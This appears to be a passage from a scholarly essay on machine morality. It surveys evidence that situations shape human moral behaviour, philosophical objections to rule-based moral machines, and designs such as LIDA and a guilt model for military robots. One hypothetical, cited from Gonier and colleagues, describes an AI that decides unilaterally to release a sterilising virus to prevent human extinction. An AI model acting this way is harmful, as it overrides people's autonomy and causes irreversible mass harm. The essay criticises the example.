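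Time pressure doesn't affect moral behaviour in general. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that players in a four-person game gave more to a common fund when they had to decide quickly. The *Registered Replication Report* (2017) combined 21 preregistered replications of that experiment. When everyone assigned to decide fast or slowly was included, the two groups' giving differed by less than half a percentage point. The hurried players had less time to think, but nobody was waiting for them, which fits the idea that a competing obligation held back some of the seminary students.

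### A coin and a crowd

The most striking result in this literature is also the least reliable. In a 1972 study of only 41 people, Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in the coin return of some public telephones, and a woman then dropped papers near each caller. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, 88% of the callers who had found a dime helped her, compared with 4% of the others.

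Blevins and Murphy repeated the experiment in 1974 and found no such difference. In a 1975 follow-up, Levin and Isen left a stamped letter in the booth to see who would post it. Weyant and Clark (1976), in *Dimes and Helping*, tried that version, and callers who found a dime posted the letter no more often than callers who didn't. FORRT's *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists this attempt as a failure and no attempts as successes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) points out that many other studies have linked good moods to helping. A pleasant surprise may well make people somewhat more helpful, but an effect of 84 percentage points from a ten-cent coin isn't credible.

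Other people's inaction may matter more. The same encyclopedia entry describes a 1969 experiment in which participants heard a crash and a woman's scream from the next room. Some 70% of those who were alone tried to help, compared with 7% of those who sat with a stranger who did nothing.

Researchers later studied security footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander stepped in 91% of the time. This is consistent with each bystander being unlikely to act, because an average of 16 were present. If each of 16 people independently had a 14% chance of acting, at least one would act in 91% of cases. The high overall rate is good for victims, but the footage doesn't show whether each bystander would have been more likely to help if alone.

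### What people say and what they do

None of these experimenters asked the participants beforehand what they thought they should do, so we can only presume that the seminary students believed in helping people who collapse in doorways. To compare judgement with behaviour, researchers need to measure both in the same people, or at least in similar groups.

Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets compared real and hypothetical choices in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018). Participants first answered a set of trolley-style dilemmas. Later, each stood in front of two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. A machine was about to give the five a painful but harmless shock unless the participant pressed a button, which would send the shock to the single mouse instead. No mouse was actually shocked. Of the people who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of a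 separate group who only imagined the scene said they would.

People's answers to the earlier dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button, although the answers were related to how people thought and felt about the decision. This is the most direct evidence that people's stated judgements can be a poor guide to their conduct, but it is limited because the dilemmas concerned human deaths and the real choice concerned mice in pain. Each person also made only one real choice, and 84% chose the same way, which left little variation to predict.

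Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues studied a more selfish temptation in *What We Say and What We Do* (2012). Participants could keep money for themselves if they let another person receive electric shocks. When they believed the money and shocks were real, they were much more willing to do this than people who only imagined the choice expected to be. In a second study, the more detail the researchers added to the imagined version, the closer the answers came to what people really did. Part of the gap between judgement and behaviour may therefore come from descriptions that leave out detail. The question "would you hurt a stranger for money?" brings a principle to mind, but people who know the sums and have seen the other person also weigh those details.

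Virtual reality falls between a description and a real event. In *You can't judge me!*, Sterna, Pilarczyk and colleagues (2024) summarise five studies that compared text dilemmas with simulated ones. Three found that people sacrificed one person to save several more often in the simulation, and two found about the same rate in both. Like the mouse experiment, the first three suggest that people are more willing to do harm for a greater good than they say. But participants know that nobody will die in a simulation, so these studies may measure how people play a vivid game.

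### Being watched

Pictures of eyes may discourage bad behaviour without encouraging good behaviour. Early experiments suggested that people behave better when they see such pictures, as they might if somebody were watching. *Artificial Surveillance Cues Do Not Increase Generosity* (2017), by Stefanie Northover and colleagues, contains two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Neither found that images of eyes made people more generous. In 2019, Keith Dear, Kevin Dutton and Elaine Fox pooled 15 experiments on antisocial behaviour, such as littering and theft, and found about 35% less of it where there were eyes. Fifteen experiments is a small set, though, and the effect on generosity also looked convincing until researchers pooled enough studies.

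A real observer can affect even hypothetical judgements. Sterna and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which participants were more likely to keep to a moral rule in dilemmas when other people were present, probably because they wanted to make a good impression. In their own version, 57 participants wearing headsets judged dilemmas both alone and in front of a lifelike virtual man who kept looking at them. His presence made them sweat slightly more, a standard sign of arousal, but did not change their judgements. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect as big as the one from human observers, but could have missed a much smaller one. Another team had already found no significant effect of a virtual observer on cheating.

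Robots might have more influence because they are physically in the room. *Using social robots to encourage honest behaviours* (Petisca, 2020) describes two earlier studies with conflicting results. In a laboratory, people cheated less when a robot looked around the room than when they were alone, and a human observer had no greater effect. In a public place, people stole less from a table of snacks when a human was watching, but not when a robot was.

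Petisca's participants guessed whether the top or the bottom of a virtual die would show the higher number. They reported each guess only after seeing the result, so nobody could catch an individual lying. But an honest group should be right about half the time.

- **A robot in the room (72 students).** Groups who were alone, or with a robot that gave instructions, were right more often than chance allows. A group with a silent, staring robot was not. But the three groups' average scores did not differ significantly.
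- **A robot on video (160 people online).** People cheated equally with and without it.
- **A robot that reacts (123 students).** When a student's score was suspiciously high, the robot made remarks such as "That is an unusual amount of luck". Cheating was no lower overall than in the other groups, although it declined over the four rounds with this robot and rose among students who were alone.
- **A friendlier robot that reacts (65 students).** It did no better than a neutral one.

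The comparison between groups in the first study doesn't support Petisca's conclusion that a robot's gaze inhibits cheating. With about 25 people in each group, two groups can cheat at nearly the same rate even though only one shows clear evidence of cheating. The robot that reacted is more promising because, unlike the staring one, it gave students a reason to think it had noticed what they were doing.

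In a separate survey by Petisca, 164 students said that being dishonest towards a robot was wrong but that they would feel little guilt about it. Many explained that a robot couldn't do anything to stop them. Here again, what people expect to feel and do depends on something other than their moral judgement.

Advice from a robot can change people's judgements, at least in hypothetical cases. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months with either a humanoid robot or a human assistant, then decided how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The study had no group without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers anyway, as people do when deciding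 who should receive a kidney.

### A partner is not an onlooker

People treat machines differently from humans when they interact with them directly. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) pooled experiments in which people interacted with either a human or an artificial partner that behaved in the same way. People were less helpful and generous towards artificial partners, by 0.65 standard deviations across nine studies. If behaviour follows a bell curve, the average person with a human partner was more generous than about 74% of people with an artificial one. Moral engagement, which includes guilt and the intention to act morally, was 0.38 standard deviations lower with artificial partners across eight studies. Trust and performance at shared tasks were about the same with both kinds of partner.

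These figures don't measure the effect of being watched, because a partner gains or loses by what someone does, while an onlooker only sees it. Someone may share less money with a chatbot because it can't spend the money, which is clearly a relevant difference. The same person might or might not behave better with a chatbot looking on. The studies of robots and virtual observers address that question, but they are smaller and less consistent. Zhou and colleagues searched for studies in February 2024, so their results don't cover how people deal with the much more capable agents of 2026.

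### Asking what is right

Moral behaviour depends on more than hurry, mood and company, because prompting people to think about right and wrong can also change what they do. In *Increasing altruistic and cooperative behaviour with simple moral nudges*, Capraro, Jagfeld and colleagues (2017) asked participants a single question just before a choice. Some had to say what they personally thought was morally right, and others what their society would consider right. Both questions increased altruism and cooperation about equally, so most of the results combine them.

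The choices came from two economic games. In the dictator game, one person receives 20 cents and may give any part of it to a stranger who has nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people each have 10 cents and may give any part of it to the other, who receives double the amount. Both do better if both give than if neither does, but each does better still by keeping the money while the other gives.

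| What people could give to | Participants | Share given, no question | Share given, after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger (dictator game) | 282 | 21.2% | 30.6% |
| The other player (prisoner's dilemma) | 257 | 32.9% | 48.0% |
| A stranger, in a second game without the question | 172 | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| A medical charity | 1,662 (both charities) | 11.7% | 17.9% |
| A fund for victims of a terrorist attack | | 16.6% | 26.1% |

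The charity results matter most, because the money went to real organisations and came out of the 50 cents participants had just earned. Some of these participants had only answered a general question about whether to help a stranger in need. Capraro and colleagues report that donations rose by about 44%, or two to four cents per person. Another experiment, with 537 people, tested whether the question in one game affected behaviour in the other. Giving rose from 30.9% to 36.8%, but none of the four separate comparisons was significant, and the pooled result was barely significant.

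Explicit moral thought can therefore change behaviour, contrary to the strongest versions of the claim that moral judgement has no effect on it. The nudge's effect also resembles a result from Princeton, where students on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan helped more often, though by an uncertain margin. But the experiments don't show that reasoning caused the change. Participants didn't have to give reasons for their answers, and the question may have reminded them of a norm, made them want to look consistent, or led them to guess what the experimenters hoped to see. Capraro and colleagues admit that they can't separate these explanations, but reply that someone who gives more because an experimenter seems to expect it is also responding to a norm. That is a fair reply if the aim is to raise money, but it leaves open whether people would give more with no experimenter to please.

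We also do not know how long the effect lasts, because the second choice came minutes after the first. Other researchers have found the opposite pattern over similar periods, with people behaving worse after doing something they considered moral. Being asked a question is also part of the situation. The nudge is therefore evidence that context affects behaviour, as well as evidence that explicit judgement does, because the same people with the same principles would have given less if nobody had asked.

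### What situationists conclude about character

The philosophers John Doris and Gilbert Harman used experiments like these to argue that most people lack the traditional virtues, a position called *situationism*. On the usual understanding, a compassionate person helps reliably across many kinds of situation, including inconvenient ones. If most people were compassionate, most subjects would have helped whether or not they had found a coin or were sitting next to someone who did nothing. They did not, so most people are not compassionate in this sense. Doris and Harman expected the same to be true of honesty, courage and the other virtues.

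Critics often say that situationists deny that character traits exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy corrects this by quoting Harman's later statement that social psychology does not show that there are no such traits. Doris accepts that people differ from one another and behave consistently in narrow circumstances. For example, someone may be reliably honest about money at work but not about where they were last night.

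Defenders of character most often reply that virtue is rare. Aristotle thought that most people avoid wrongdoing because they fear punishment, so he would not have been surprised that they walk past a man in a doorway. This reply protects virtue ethics as an account of how people should be, but it accepts the situationists' account of how most people are, which is what matters for modeling human conduct.

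A more ambitious reply is that people who behave differently in different situations may be responding to good reasons. A wise person sometimes fights and sometimes runs away. The late seminary student had made a promise, and a participant who stayed seated after a scream may have trusted the calm stranger's judgment about the noise. This reply works well for conflicts between duties, but it doesn't apply to the students who never realized that the man might need help. It also fails when nobody would offer the influence as a reason. If finding a dime does affect whether people help, not having found one still doesn't excuse a failure to help.

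The dispute therefore depends heavily on which effects are real. Hurry and promises are partly relevant, so a person with good judgement could respond to them. The effect that failed to replicate was the coin's, which was the clearest case of an irrelevant influence.

### How large and how reliable the effects are

| Influence | Reported effect | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a coin | 84 points more helping | Very weak: 41 people, and later attempts failed |
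| Being late | 53 points less helping | Moderate for the direction, weak for the size |
| Real mice instead of imagined ones | 18 points more people diverting the shock | Moderate: one experiment |
| A question about what is right | 6 to 15 points more giving | Fairly good over minutes: about 2,900 people, one team |
| An artificial partner | 0.65 standard deviations less generosity | Good: nine studies with consistent results |
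| Pictures of eyes | No more generosity, perhaps less antisocial behaviour | Good for the first, uncertain for the second |
| A robot or virtual onlooker | No dependable effect | Mixed results from small studies |

The largest effects come from the smallest experiments. One would expect this even if every researcher was honest, because a study of 40 people reaches statistical significance only when the observed difference happens to be very large, and journals have preferred significant results. The true effects of most small situational changes are probably closer to the 6 to 15 points found for moral nudges than to the 84 points found in the coin experiment.

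The evidence that behaviour varies with the situation is much stronger than the evidence for any single example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most of the scientists involved accept this because many kinds of evidence support it, and few of the philosophers who defend character dispute it. How far people depart from their own moral judgements is less certain, because very few experiments have recorded both what a person judged and what that person did.

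## The objection that machine morality models the wrong component

The evidence that situations change what people do is one part of a larger argument against machine morality. In full, the argument has three premises:

1. Logic engines, preference aggregators and language models all turn a description of a situation into a verdict by symbolic inference.
2. Other processes, most of them sensitive to context, mainly shape what people do when something moral is at stake.
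3. A moral machine must model whatever shapes moral behaviour.

If all three premises are true, the builders of all three kinds of system are modelling the wrong component. However, the premises fit some kinds of system better than others.

| | Does it infer verdicts from symbols? | Does it leave out what shapes behaviour? | Does its purpose require including it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic engines | Yes | Yes, unless a programmer writes it in | Rarely, since most are meant to advise or act well |
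| Preference aggregators | Only when applying the weights | Mostly | Only if the aim is to predict conduct |
| Language models | Not in the computation, sometimes in the text | Partly | Depends on the use |

The premise about inference describes logic engines accurately, but it fits preference aggregators and language models poorly. A critic could weaken it to the claim that all three start from a description and return a verdict. That is true of nearly every system described so far, but the objection would then no longer be about symbols.

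Situations affect human conduct, but the premise that they mainly determine it is poorly supported. Nobody has measured how much of it they explain, and people gave more when they were asked what is right. The three approaches also leave out different things. A logic engine has no equivalent of being in a hurry. A preference aggregator picks up the effects of boredom or hurry on voters' answers, but has no record of what those voters would do on a real road. Language models have learned from many accounts of people failing to live up to their principles, and some predicted that people would shield a friend whom the models judged it right to report.

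A machine needs to model whatever shapes human behaviour only if it is meant to predict or explain what people do. Few builders have had that aim, so the objection's premise fails for most uses. A care robot is supposed to treat patients well regardless of how nurses behave when they are tired. Even a purely descriptive system may not need to model conduct. Delphi's task was to predict what people would call wrong, and people can call something wrong and still do it.

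### What the published critics argue

Some builders of moral machines hope that programming ethics will teach us about human morality. The computer scientist James Gips wrote in 1994 that it might even teach people to behave more ethically. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that ethical theories have little to do with how people reason morally, so a program that applies one can't explain human morality. They cite research on how emotion, our evolutionary past and irrelevant situational factors influence moral reasoning. In their view, a machine meant to emulate human morality would have to combine all of these instead of relying on theory alone.

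This claim concerns only the descriptive aim, where it is mostly right. A program that applied utilitarianism perfectly would be a poor model of the tired nurse. But "little to do with" is too strong, because people's choices in trolley cases tend to match the doctrine of double effect, whether or not they have heard of it.

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, answer that building these machines can still be instructive, because philosophers disagree about whether an algorithm could capture morality and trying to write one is a way to find out. They also mention the Andersons' claim that MedEthEx extracted from experts' verdicts a principle of medical ethics that nobody had stated before. That would be a discovery about which verdicts experts give, but it wouldn't show that the experts had used the principle, just as an equation for a ball's path doesn't show that a fielder solves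 it before making the catch.

Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, apply the psychology to machines that only give advice. They criticise a proposal by the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu, in which users would enter their moral principles and experts would add a few limits, such as never advising anyone to kill or steal. The program would then gather the facts and work out, consistently and without emotion, what the user's principles require.

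Liu and colleagues object that nobody has a fixed set of principles to enter. The brain attaches values both to actions and to predicted outcomes, as in Cushman's account, and the balance between the two shifts with experience, time, goals and the complexity of the task. Users therefore never have an unbiased moment in which to enter their "true" values. Events can also change people's values quickly. Someone who had just watched the video of George Floyd's murder might care far more about racial justice than the week before, but the program would still apply last week's settings.

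Defenders of the adviser might reply that it exists to cure this inconsistency. Liu and colleagues answer that every mental representation of a situation simplifies it, that different representations emphasise different features, and that no objective standard makes one of them superior. They therefore regard shifting priorities as a necessary or valuable part of human thinking. But if no representation were better than any other, nobody could fault people for paying less attention to causes and intentions when they blame members of another group, which is one of Liu and colleagues' own examples. Some variation is useful, but this kind is prejudice, and a fixed principle is one way to catch it.

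Their doubts about how people would use the advice are harder to answer. People tend to accept advice that suits the views they already hold, so an adviser that learned from their reactions could simply come to agree with them. Liu and colleagues are more hopeful about a narrow adviser for doctors, because medicine already has widely accepted principles, trained ethicists and plenty of records. In 2022 they thought that following each user's changing priorities in every situation might require artificial general intelligence. Chat models can now at least take account of the priorities a user mentions that day, but this adaptability also makes it easy for them to flatter the user.

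Richter's *Limitations of Computational Morality* (2026) argues that rule-based systems and neural networks both rely on "unexplained explainers", which are essential to a model but come from outside it.

In rule-based systems, one unexplained element is the order of priority between rules. Richter discusses the non-monotonic system by Limarga and colleagues, in which a duty can override a calculation of consequences when new evidence comes in. The program changes its conclusion, but its designers had already decided that duties take priority, and users can't discuss that decision with it. In neural networks, the unexplained element is the goal of the training. Wu and Lin trained a robot to fetch milk by the fastest route while attending to crying babies on the way. The robot learned from human examples to stop for the babies and outperformed people at the task. Richter objects that such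 training reinforces behaviour already in the data without examining its purpose or justification.

Richter makes a similar complaint about *constitutional AI*, an approach Anthropic has adopted in which a model learns from the feedback of other models that follow written principles. In one study, the principles discouraged traits such as a stated desire for power. He thinks this works more at a psychological level than a moral one, and that someone still has to justify the principles.

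Richter argues against Mikhail that people learn from their culture, and from practical knowledge of how things work, to distinguish ends, means and side effects, so the distinctions can't come from an innate moral grammar. Mikhail allows that innate dispositions need suitable experience and that a hostile environment can impede them. Richter replies that a child alone on an island would meet no bad examples. If the island still counts as hostile because it has no social life, he argues, then social practices may be more fundamental than innate dispositions.

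That conclusion doesn't follow. A child who never encounters language won't learn one, but may still have been born with a capacity for grammar. Whether people learn a distinction is also a separate question from whether they apply it by following rules, since chess players follow rules they have learned.

Richter locates morality in social practices, in which people give, ask for and dispute reasons. He objects that machines can't examine their own principles as people can, which is almost the opposite of van Wynsberghe and Robbins's objection that ethical theory doesn't describe how people think. Both objections may be justified, but Richter's doesn't support the idea that reason-giving is the wrong thing to model, because he wants machines to do more of it. He also concedes that language models seem able to take part in exchanging reasons.

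### Good judgement without a rulebook

An older version of the objection concerns good people instead of average ones. *Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) describes a kind person as reliably sensitive to what situations require, and compares this sensitivity to perception. If someone could write down what the kind person knows, a logic engine could derive each kind act from a general principle and a fact about the case. McDowell doubts that anyone could. He argues that however subtle the rules were, applying them mechanically would sometimes seem wrong even to the person who wrote them. This could happen without her changing her mind, because no formula had ever captured her view.

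McDowell anticipates the objection that judgement without a formula can't be consistent, and he answers it with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone who is told to keep adding 2 gets every number right up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is going on in the same way. His earlier answers fitted our rule, but they didn't prove that a mechanism in his mind was holding him to it, and neither do anyone else's. McDowell concludes that we depend on a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing again. If even arithmetic depends on that sense, moral judgement is no less rational for depending on it too.

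This removes one reason for insisting that morality must have a code, but it doesn't show that morality lacks one. Arithmetic depends on the same shared sense, yet machines can add. McDowell argues directly against a moral code mainly by appealing to experience and to Aristotle, who held that generalisations about conduct are true only for the most part.

McDowell's two-stage account of a good person's reasons is more useful for assessing machines. Suppose a woman is about to leave for a party when she learns that a friend is in trouble and would welcome comfort. Many facts could influence her, including her promise to the host and how much she has looked forward to the evening. In the first stage, her friend's need stands out as the fact to act on. In the second, that fact combines with her concern for her friends, and she stays to comfort this one. A theorem prover could carry out the second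 stage, but McDowell argues that no ranking of concerns could replace the first, because nobody can rank concerns in advance for every predicament.

Seeing one fact as decisive is also different from giving it the highest score. When a courageous person sees that she must help someone, the danger stops being a reason to leave for the moment, rather than being outweighed. McDowell calls this silencing. The Moral Machine voting model can't represent it, because every feature always contributes to the total. A logic engine can, with a rule that cancels a reason, but someone has to write the conditions for cancelling it.

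Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of early AI, reached a similar view by thinking about skill. In the 1980s, he and his brother Stuart described how a learner driver follows rules, such as changing gear at a set speed, while an expert responds to the road and the sound of the engine without consulting any rule. They thought ethical expertise develops in much the same way, in which case a logic engine would model the beginner.

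The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) notes that comparing virtue to a skill such as riding a bicycle risks underrating how much judgement and reasoning good conduct involves. Formosa and Ryan offer another answer, which is that machines have become experts at Go even though people struggle to write down how to play it like an expert. Expertise without explicit rules is therefore a problem for logic engines but not for machines that learn. Morality may still be harder to learn than Go, because every game of Go has a winner but moral judgement, as Richter points out, has no agreed benchmark.

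### Principles that allow exceptions

Jonathan Dancy goes further than McDowell. He is the leading defender of *particularism*, the view that moral thought doesn't depend on principles. He argues for it mainly from *holism* about reasons, the view that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a remark's humour is often a reason to make it, but may be no reason at all if the remark would also be offensive. A receptive audience allows the humour to count as a reason, and an unduly sombre mood makes it a stronger one.

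If holism is true, some moral machines have the wrong structure. In GenEth and the Moral Machine model, a feature always counts in the same direction. Delphi was more flexible, because an added motive could reverse its verdict.

Philosophers who defend principles, known as generalists, reply that holism is compatible with rules, because facts may cancel or strengthen one another in regular ways. Kant, for example, arguably thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an act only when it is consistent with the moral law, which is both a holist view of happiness and a strict principle. Dancy responds that principles of this kind would be "cosmic accidents". That objection matters more to philosophers than to programmers, who could use an accidental rule as long as it kept giving the right answers.

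Many generalists also defend principles that allow exceptions. Richard Holton suggests that "lying is wrong" has a hidden clause, so that an act is wrong if it is a lie "and that's it", meaning that no other principle supersedes this one given the facts. Mark Lance and Margaret Little hold that lying is wrong under normal conditions. A game in which deception is part of the fun isn't normal, so the usual objection to lying doesn't arise and nothing has to outweigh it. Non-monotonic logic, with its "unless" rules, offers a way to program such principles.

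Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that good judgement depends on principles. They think a wise person can judge well in situations she has never met only because morality has a pattern, with a limited number of facts that can be reasons and a limited number that can cancel those reasons. Critics reply that people acquire other kinds of knowledge without principles, and that even a wise person may fail in a completely new situation. Comparing moral judgement to perception doesn't settle whether it depends on principles, because fluent speakers can just see that a sentence is ungrammatical even though grammar has rules.

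The generalists show that context-sensitive judgement is compatible with principles, but their principles work only for someone who can tell when conditions are normal. Before a person can say "and that's it", she has to look for anything else that matters and find nothing. A logic engine that treats missing facts as false draws the same conclusion as soon as it reaches the end of its list of facts.

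Philosophers also distinguish standards, which explain why acts are right, from guides, which help people decide what to do. "Buy low and sell high" is a correct standard for investors but useless as a guide. Similarly, there might be a complete set of moral standards that no robot could apply to the situations it encounters on a hospital ward.

### Whether a good machine needs human psychology

The most direct reply to the objection is that a machine built to act well doesn't have to work the way people do. Formosa and Ryan accept that emotions may be essential to good human decisions but doubt that they are essential to good decisions in general. They compare a human driver with a driverless car when each must either hit a tree, killing the person inside, or hit a child. The human would act on instinct, while the car could have time to take moral considerations into account.

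Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that calling a machine morally better than us presupposes objective moral truths that we can know. That demand is too strong. A hospital doesn't need to settle what moral truth is to tell that a robot that never forces tablets on competent patients is better than one that sometimes does. The driving example is weak for a different reason, since extra time helps only if the car considers the right things.

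Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also argue that machines need only be safe, just as we put guards on lawn mowers rather than teach them ethics. Formosa and Ryan agree that safety is enough for a toaster, but argue that it can't settle who gets a scarce medicine or whether to respect a refusal that endangers the patient. They add that a merely safe robot might never push you into a river but wouldn't try to pull you out.

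In *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy*, Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio (2021) consider the objection that a machine will never ignore its values because it is late for a meeting, so research on lateness is irrelevant to machines. They answer that leaving out such human quirks could produce a cold and heartless morality. In their example, an AI calculates that population growth gives humanity a 60% chance of extinction and releases a virus that sterilises half of the people who catch it. Gonier and colleagues expect most people to judge this by imagining the effect on themselves and their families, without using any theory about autonomy.

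They may be right about how people would react. But the AI went wrong by ignoring people's wish to decide for themselves whether to have children, and a rule could protect that wish. Making the AI prone to hurry or obedience would not have helped. The example better supports the case for what Gonier and colleagues call cognitive empathy, the ability to understand accurately what someone else feels, because a machine without it will miss facts that ought to count.

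The appeal to normative aims therefore defeats the premise that a moral machine must model whatever shapes behaviour. It doesn't answer McDowell, because he was describing good judgement. If judging well requires seeing which fact matters, a machine that judges well needs some way of identifying that fact, even if its way is nothing like ours.

Another reply is that many effects of the situation are errors, which a machine should not make. Logic engines avoid them automatically, but systems that learn from people may not. Mentioning a foul smell, for example, changed language models' verdicts. Removing errors requires separating relevant from irrelevant context, which can be difficult even for hurry. A nurse's hurry is irrelevant to whether a patient may refuse a tablet, but it matters to whether the nurse should spend ten minutes discussing the refusal if someone down the corridor urgently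 needs insulin. A builder who removed hurry as a bias would lose that consideration too. The reply works for clear errors, but in harder cases it depends on the discernment that critics say machines lack.

Defenders of reason-giving can also say that stated reasons are valuable because other people can challenge them, even when they don't reveal how a judgement came about. Formosa and Ryan add that people can trust a machine more deeply if they understand the principles it acts on.

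How useful the reasons are depends on the system. The clause that GenEth cites is the one that produced its verdict, so correcting the clause changes later verdicts. An aggregator can provide only weights. A language model may give an excellent reason that had no influence on its answer. People can still assess that reason on its merits, as an appeal court assesses a written ruling without knowing what the judge was thinking, but refuting it may not change what the model does next time.

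Accountability doesn't strictly require a machine to give reasons. Formosa and Ryan point out that the law can hold dog owners responsible for what their dogs do, although owners don't fully control them. This works even though dogs can't give reasons, and regulators could likewise make manufacturers or owners take full legal responsibility for driverless cars. Reasons are still useful because they can help people find a mistake before it harms anyone.

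The remaining reply is that unconscious processes may be computational. Liu and colleagues describe the brain as running decision algorithms, and Cushman's learning rule is a short formula. McDowell also allows for a physiological mechanism that would explain why people go on as they do. The psychology therefore gives no reason to think that machines can't have such processes. But computation includes much more than symbolic inference, so the reply shows only that builders could model these processes, not that existing logic engines or aggregators do.

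### Noticing what matters

The version of the objection that best withstands criticism holds that the hard part of moral judgement is noticing what is morally relevant, and that someone has already done this before the machine's procedure starts. This version makes no claim about symbols or about how most people behave.

Suppose a patient refuses her evening tablet because it is white and her heart tablets have always been pink. A robot given the description "competent patient refuses heart tablet" can weigh her autonomy against her health, or work out what thousands of people would prefer, and reach a defensible verdict. A nurse who notices the colour checks the packet and finds that the pharmacy has sent the wrong drug. The robot reasoned correctly from a description that did not match the patient's situation.

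This version of the objection applies to machines with normative aims, because a good adviser has to notice such things too. It is compatible with defeasible principles, because someone has to know when to apply them. It does not depend on how strongly hurry affects people, although some of the hurried students at Princeton seem to have failed in this way.

The objection applies most clearly to logic engines, because the ethicist who scores the options for GenEth has already noticed what matters. It applies to preference aggregators in much the same way, because their designers choose the features before anyone votes.

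Language models weaken the objection considerably because they can pick out relevant details from a page of prose without being given a list of features to look for. Half of the models in Kilov and colleagues' harder test did this about as well as laypeople, so machines can do some of this noticing, at least in text.

But the writer has already chosen what to put in the text, and no model can notice the colour of the tablet if the writer left it out. That test also prompted the models for morally relevant features, which implied that there were some to find. McDowell's kind person gets no such hint while she is putting on her coat for the party. A comparable test for a machine would give it another task, such as updating medication records, and check whether it noticed that a drug didn't match the prescription. Snoswell and colleagues' survey suggests that such tests are very rare.

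The objection matters less when people can control the setting. Formosa and Ryan discuss Robbins's idea of *envelopment*, which means restricting an AI system to a setting where its inputs, outputs and boundaries are known. A dishwasher, for example, works inside a closed box. In such a setting, designers can do most of the noticing in advance, and a logic engine with good rules may be enough. Formosa and Ryan doubt that anyone could enclose a road so completely, because a person or an animal may always get in. A locked pill dispenser is close to a closed box, but the ward around it is not, because it has visitors, wrong deliveries and patients who have just had bad news.

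## Systems that model context, emotion and habit

Some researchers have tried to build what the critics find missing by designing machines with a counterpart to attention, guilt, habit or a sense of context. A machine with such additions may still rely only on symbolic inference, because context can be encoded as one more explicit fact for a rule to use.

### Feelings that direct attention

LIDA, a design for a general-purpose artificial mind, comes closest to tackling the problem of noticing what matters. Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis based it on global workspace theory, in which many specialised processes in the brain compete for attention and the winner's information becomes available to all the others. *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (Wallach, Franklin and Allen, 2010) explains how LIDA could make moral decisions with the same mechanisms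 it uses for any other decision.

LIDA works in overlapping cycles of about 0.3 seconds. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Input from the sensors activates nodes in a network. Nodes stand for objects, actions and categories, and also for feelings, each of which is always positive or always negative.
2. The active nodes call up memories, and small programs combine everything into a model of the current situation.
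3. Other small programs, known as attention codelets, each put forward part of this model. Parts with strong feelings attached are more likely to win.
4. The winning part goes to every module and activates the stored actions that fit it. Feelings strengthen or weaken these candidates, and LIDA carries out one of them.

Suppose a robot running LIDA is about to hand over a white tablet, and an earlier mix-up has left a strong negative feeling linked to tablets of an unexpected colour. The colour might then win the competition for attention, and the robot would check the packet. Nobody would need to write a rule about colour, but the robot would need the earlier mix-up to learn from. Wallach (2007) suggested in a talk that feelings work similarly in people, whose likes and dislikes frame what they think it appropriate to consider.

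Most choices take a single cycle, but an unfamiliar situation can start a longer process. In one example, an employee thinks of copying the company's expensive Photoshop software onto a home computer. One codelet proposes this, which starts a timer. Memory links copying with stealing, so the rule against stealing is retrieved, and a second codelet uses that rule to object, which stops the timer. A third may support the proposal because most of the use would be for work, which restarts the timer. If the timer runs out before another objection appears, LIDA acts on the proposal. The timer gets a little shorter with each restart, and an approaching deadline shortens it further, so LIDA, somewhat like a person in a hurry, can act before it has dealt with every objection.

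LIDA can also form moral habits. After many such debates, it may create a single node for "don't copy software without a licence", with negative feelings attached. That node suppresses the proposal before it gets any attention. McHugh and colleagues suggested that people's rules become automatic in a similar way.

Wallach and colleagues call LIDA neither symbolic nor connectionist (based on neural networks), because its nodes stay tied to perception. But its deliberation comes close to symbolic inference, because the rule against stealing is a stored structure, and deleting it would remove the objection that depends on it. The competition for attention is unlike symbolic inference because it depends on levels of activation.

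In 2010, LIDA was only partly built and had not been shown making a moral decision. Its predecessor, IDA, did run, but its task was finding new posts for US sailors. Wallach and colleagues admit that somebody would still have to design codelets sensitive to morally relevant information, such as facial expressions, so much of what the system notices would depend on its designers. Feelings can also misdirect attention, for example when they are reactions to people outside one's own group.

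### Guilt as a running total

In *An ethical adaptor* (2009), Arkin and Ulam gave a military robot a simulated emotion that limits what it can do after a mistake. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes how this emotion works alongside a logic engine that checks each strike in advance. In one simulation, the engine stopped a drone from attacking enemy soldiers at a funeral because a rule protected the cemetery as a cultural landmark.

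Guilt comes in after a strike. The robot compares the damage with what it had predicted, and its guilt increases if the damage was worse by more than a set margin. Criticism from operators can increase it too. Leaving out two terms that play no part in the example below, the formula is

guilt added = *a* × (*w*₁ × friendly deaths + *w*₂ × civilian deaths + *w*₃ × excess civilian deaths + *w*₄ × excess building damage)

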